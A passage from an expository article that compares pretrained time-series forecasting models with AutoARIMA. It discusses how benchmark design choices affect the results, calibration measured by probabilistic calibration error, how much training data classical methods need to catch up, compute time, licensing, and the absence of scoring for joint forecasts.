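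Live benchmarks such as TS-Arena and Impermanent avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist. Shchur and colleagues point out that researchers may then have to wait months for a result. The test on recent economic data is a partial substitute, but it was run after the outcomes were known.

### Other reasons the results differ

To save time, fev-bench limited the statistical methods to the latest 1,000 observations and a season of at most 200 periods. A thousand observations cover about six weeks of hourly data, or three and a half days of five-minute data. Chronos-2 could use 8,192 observations. Thirteen tasks use one-minute or five-minute data, whose daily cycles of 1,440 and 288 periods exceed the limit on the season. The limits must account for some of AutoARIMA's deficit on these tasks, though a user with thousands of such series would probably have to impose similar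 ones.

On the 42 fev-bench tasks with regressors that change over time, Chronos-2's quantile skill was 47.0% with the regressors and 40.9% without them. If AutoARIMA runs without the same regressors, part of Chronos-2's lead comes from the extra information. That can't be the main reason for the lead, because Chronos-Bolt ignores regressors and still has a much higher skill than AutoARIMA.

AutoARIMA exceeded the six-hour limit on four of the 100 tasks, so the organisers substituted the seasonal naive score, which counts as zero skill. Excluding those tasks would raise AutoARIMA's quantile skill only slightly, from 21.3% to about 22.1%.

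fev-bench weights tasks equally, so a task with one electricity price series counts as much toward the average as M5's 30,490 daily sales series. Olivares and colleagues criticise equal weighting for giving small datasets too much influence, and they use weighted averages instead. Monthly M4 series make up 46% of the series in their 15 datasets, so weighting by number of series would give that one dataset nearly half the weight.

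Scores also depend on the choice of tasks. Only 17 of fev-bench's 100 tasks use monthly, quarterly or yearly data, which make up most of the M competitions. Giving each group of frequencies equal weight raised the win rate of the combination of statistical methods against other models from 45.5% to 52.7%. On a 20-task subset intended to represent the full benchmark, AutoARIMA's quantile skill was 31.4%, ten percentage points higher than on all 100 tasks, but it trailed every pretrained model on both sets.

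### A separate test of calibration

Pinball loss and CRPS mix two things: whether the stated probabilities are right and how precise the forecast is. A method with accurate point forecasts can score well even if its probabilities are off. Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured the probabilities alone. For each quantile level $\tau$, they compared $\tau$ with the share of outcomes at or below the forecast, then averaged the gaps over nine levels:

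$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{\tau}\left|\tau - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{y_i \le q_{\tau,i}\}\right|$$

PCE stands for probabilistic calibration error, and $q_{\tau,i}$ is the forecast quantile for outcome $i$. If 96% of outcomes fall below a method's 90% quantiles, that level contributes a gap of 6 percentage points.

The comparison included five pretrained models, an ARIMA model with orders chosen by AutoARIMA, and N-BEATS, a neural network trained separately for each dataset. The six datasets covered product reviews, Walmart sales, blood glucose, heart rate, crime and patents. The pretrained models generally had errors near or below 5 points, except on the patent data, where every method did badly. ARIMA was usually worse. On the glucose data, ARIMA had the best pinball loss but not the best calibration.

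ARIMA's miscalibration here was mostly underconfidence, meaning its intervals were too wide. On the M3 series, by contrast, Ellis found that its 80% intervals were too narrow, covering only 74% of outcomes. The two studies used different data, and they also measured calibration differently, since Adler and colleagues averaged the results for the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. Fat-tailed errors may partly explain the underconfidence, because they make a normal model's central intervals too wide, as in the volatile-market example.

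Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They kept the pretrained networks fixed and replaced only the final part, which turns the network's output into a distribution. With a normal distribution, the forecasts were consistently underconfident and usually less well calibrated than with a Student-t distribution, a mixture of distributions or direct quantiles, which all worked about equally well. Since only the final part changed, the normal distribution was the cause.

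The assumption of normal errors may not be the only cause of ARIMA's poor calibration. ARIMA was also less well calibrated than the pretrained models on two simulated datasets that meet its assumptions exactly, one of pure noise and one from a one-lag autoregression, both with normal errors. This suggests that how the researchers fitted or applied the model also contributed.

### When a pretrained model is worth the trouble

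Jerome and Simon asked how much training data the classical methods need to match a pretrained model's point forecasts. They trained their four classical methods on 2% to 100% of the available history. The break-even point is the smallest number of observations at which the best of the four matches the best pretrained model.

The classical methods never caught up with the pretrained models on 16 of 30 datasets. They caught up on six datasets with 5% of the data or less, in one case with 21 observations, and needed at least 20% on the other eight. With the full history, a classical method was ahead on 12 datasets, and ARIMA was the best classical method on five of those.

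A classifier using four simple features of the data, such as length and seasonal strength, predicted a dataset's group correctly 40% of the time, whereas always guessing "never catches up" would have been right 53% of the time. The study's one rule is to start with a pretrained model when there are fewer than 700 training observations and some seasonality, then check again as data accumulate. On five of the ten datasets that meet this condition, a classical method eventually overtook the pretrained model, at least for a time. For all other datasets, Jerome and Simon recommend a small trial.

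These results probably understate how well ARIMA can forecast, given the limits on season length and history described earlier. For collections of many series, the researchers also averaged up to 200 series into one, and an averaged series is smoother than the individual series a business has to forecast.

The pretrained models now take less computing time than automatic ARIMA. On monthly series of 96 observations, AutoARIMA took 2.4 seconds per series on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 0.025 seconds on a consumer graphics card and 0.047 seconds on an ordinary processor using 12 threads. At those speeds, 30,490 series would take AutoARIMA about 20 hours on one core and TimesFM-3 about 13 minutes on the graphics card.

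A pretrained model's licence can rule it out regardless of its accuracy. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's parameters, so a retailer would need a separate licence. TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 have no such restriction.

### Joint forecasts

None of these comparisons scores a joint forecast. The TimesFM-3, calibration and break-even studies forecast one series at a time, as do Olivares and colleagues. In fev-bench, 35 tasks contain several related target series, but the benchmark scores each series and each date separately, so errors in the predicted correlations between series or between dates don't affect the score.

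On those 35 tasks, using the related series raised quantile skill only from 54.4% to 55.0% for Chronos-2 and from 54.1% to 54.7% for Toto-1.0. The experiments that did score dependence, using the energy and variogram scores, started from pretrained models' forecasts and did not include ARIMA. So there is no direct evidence on whether separate ARIMA models with jointly resampled errors would forecast a combined shortage better or worse than a pretrained model.
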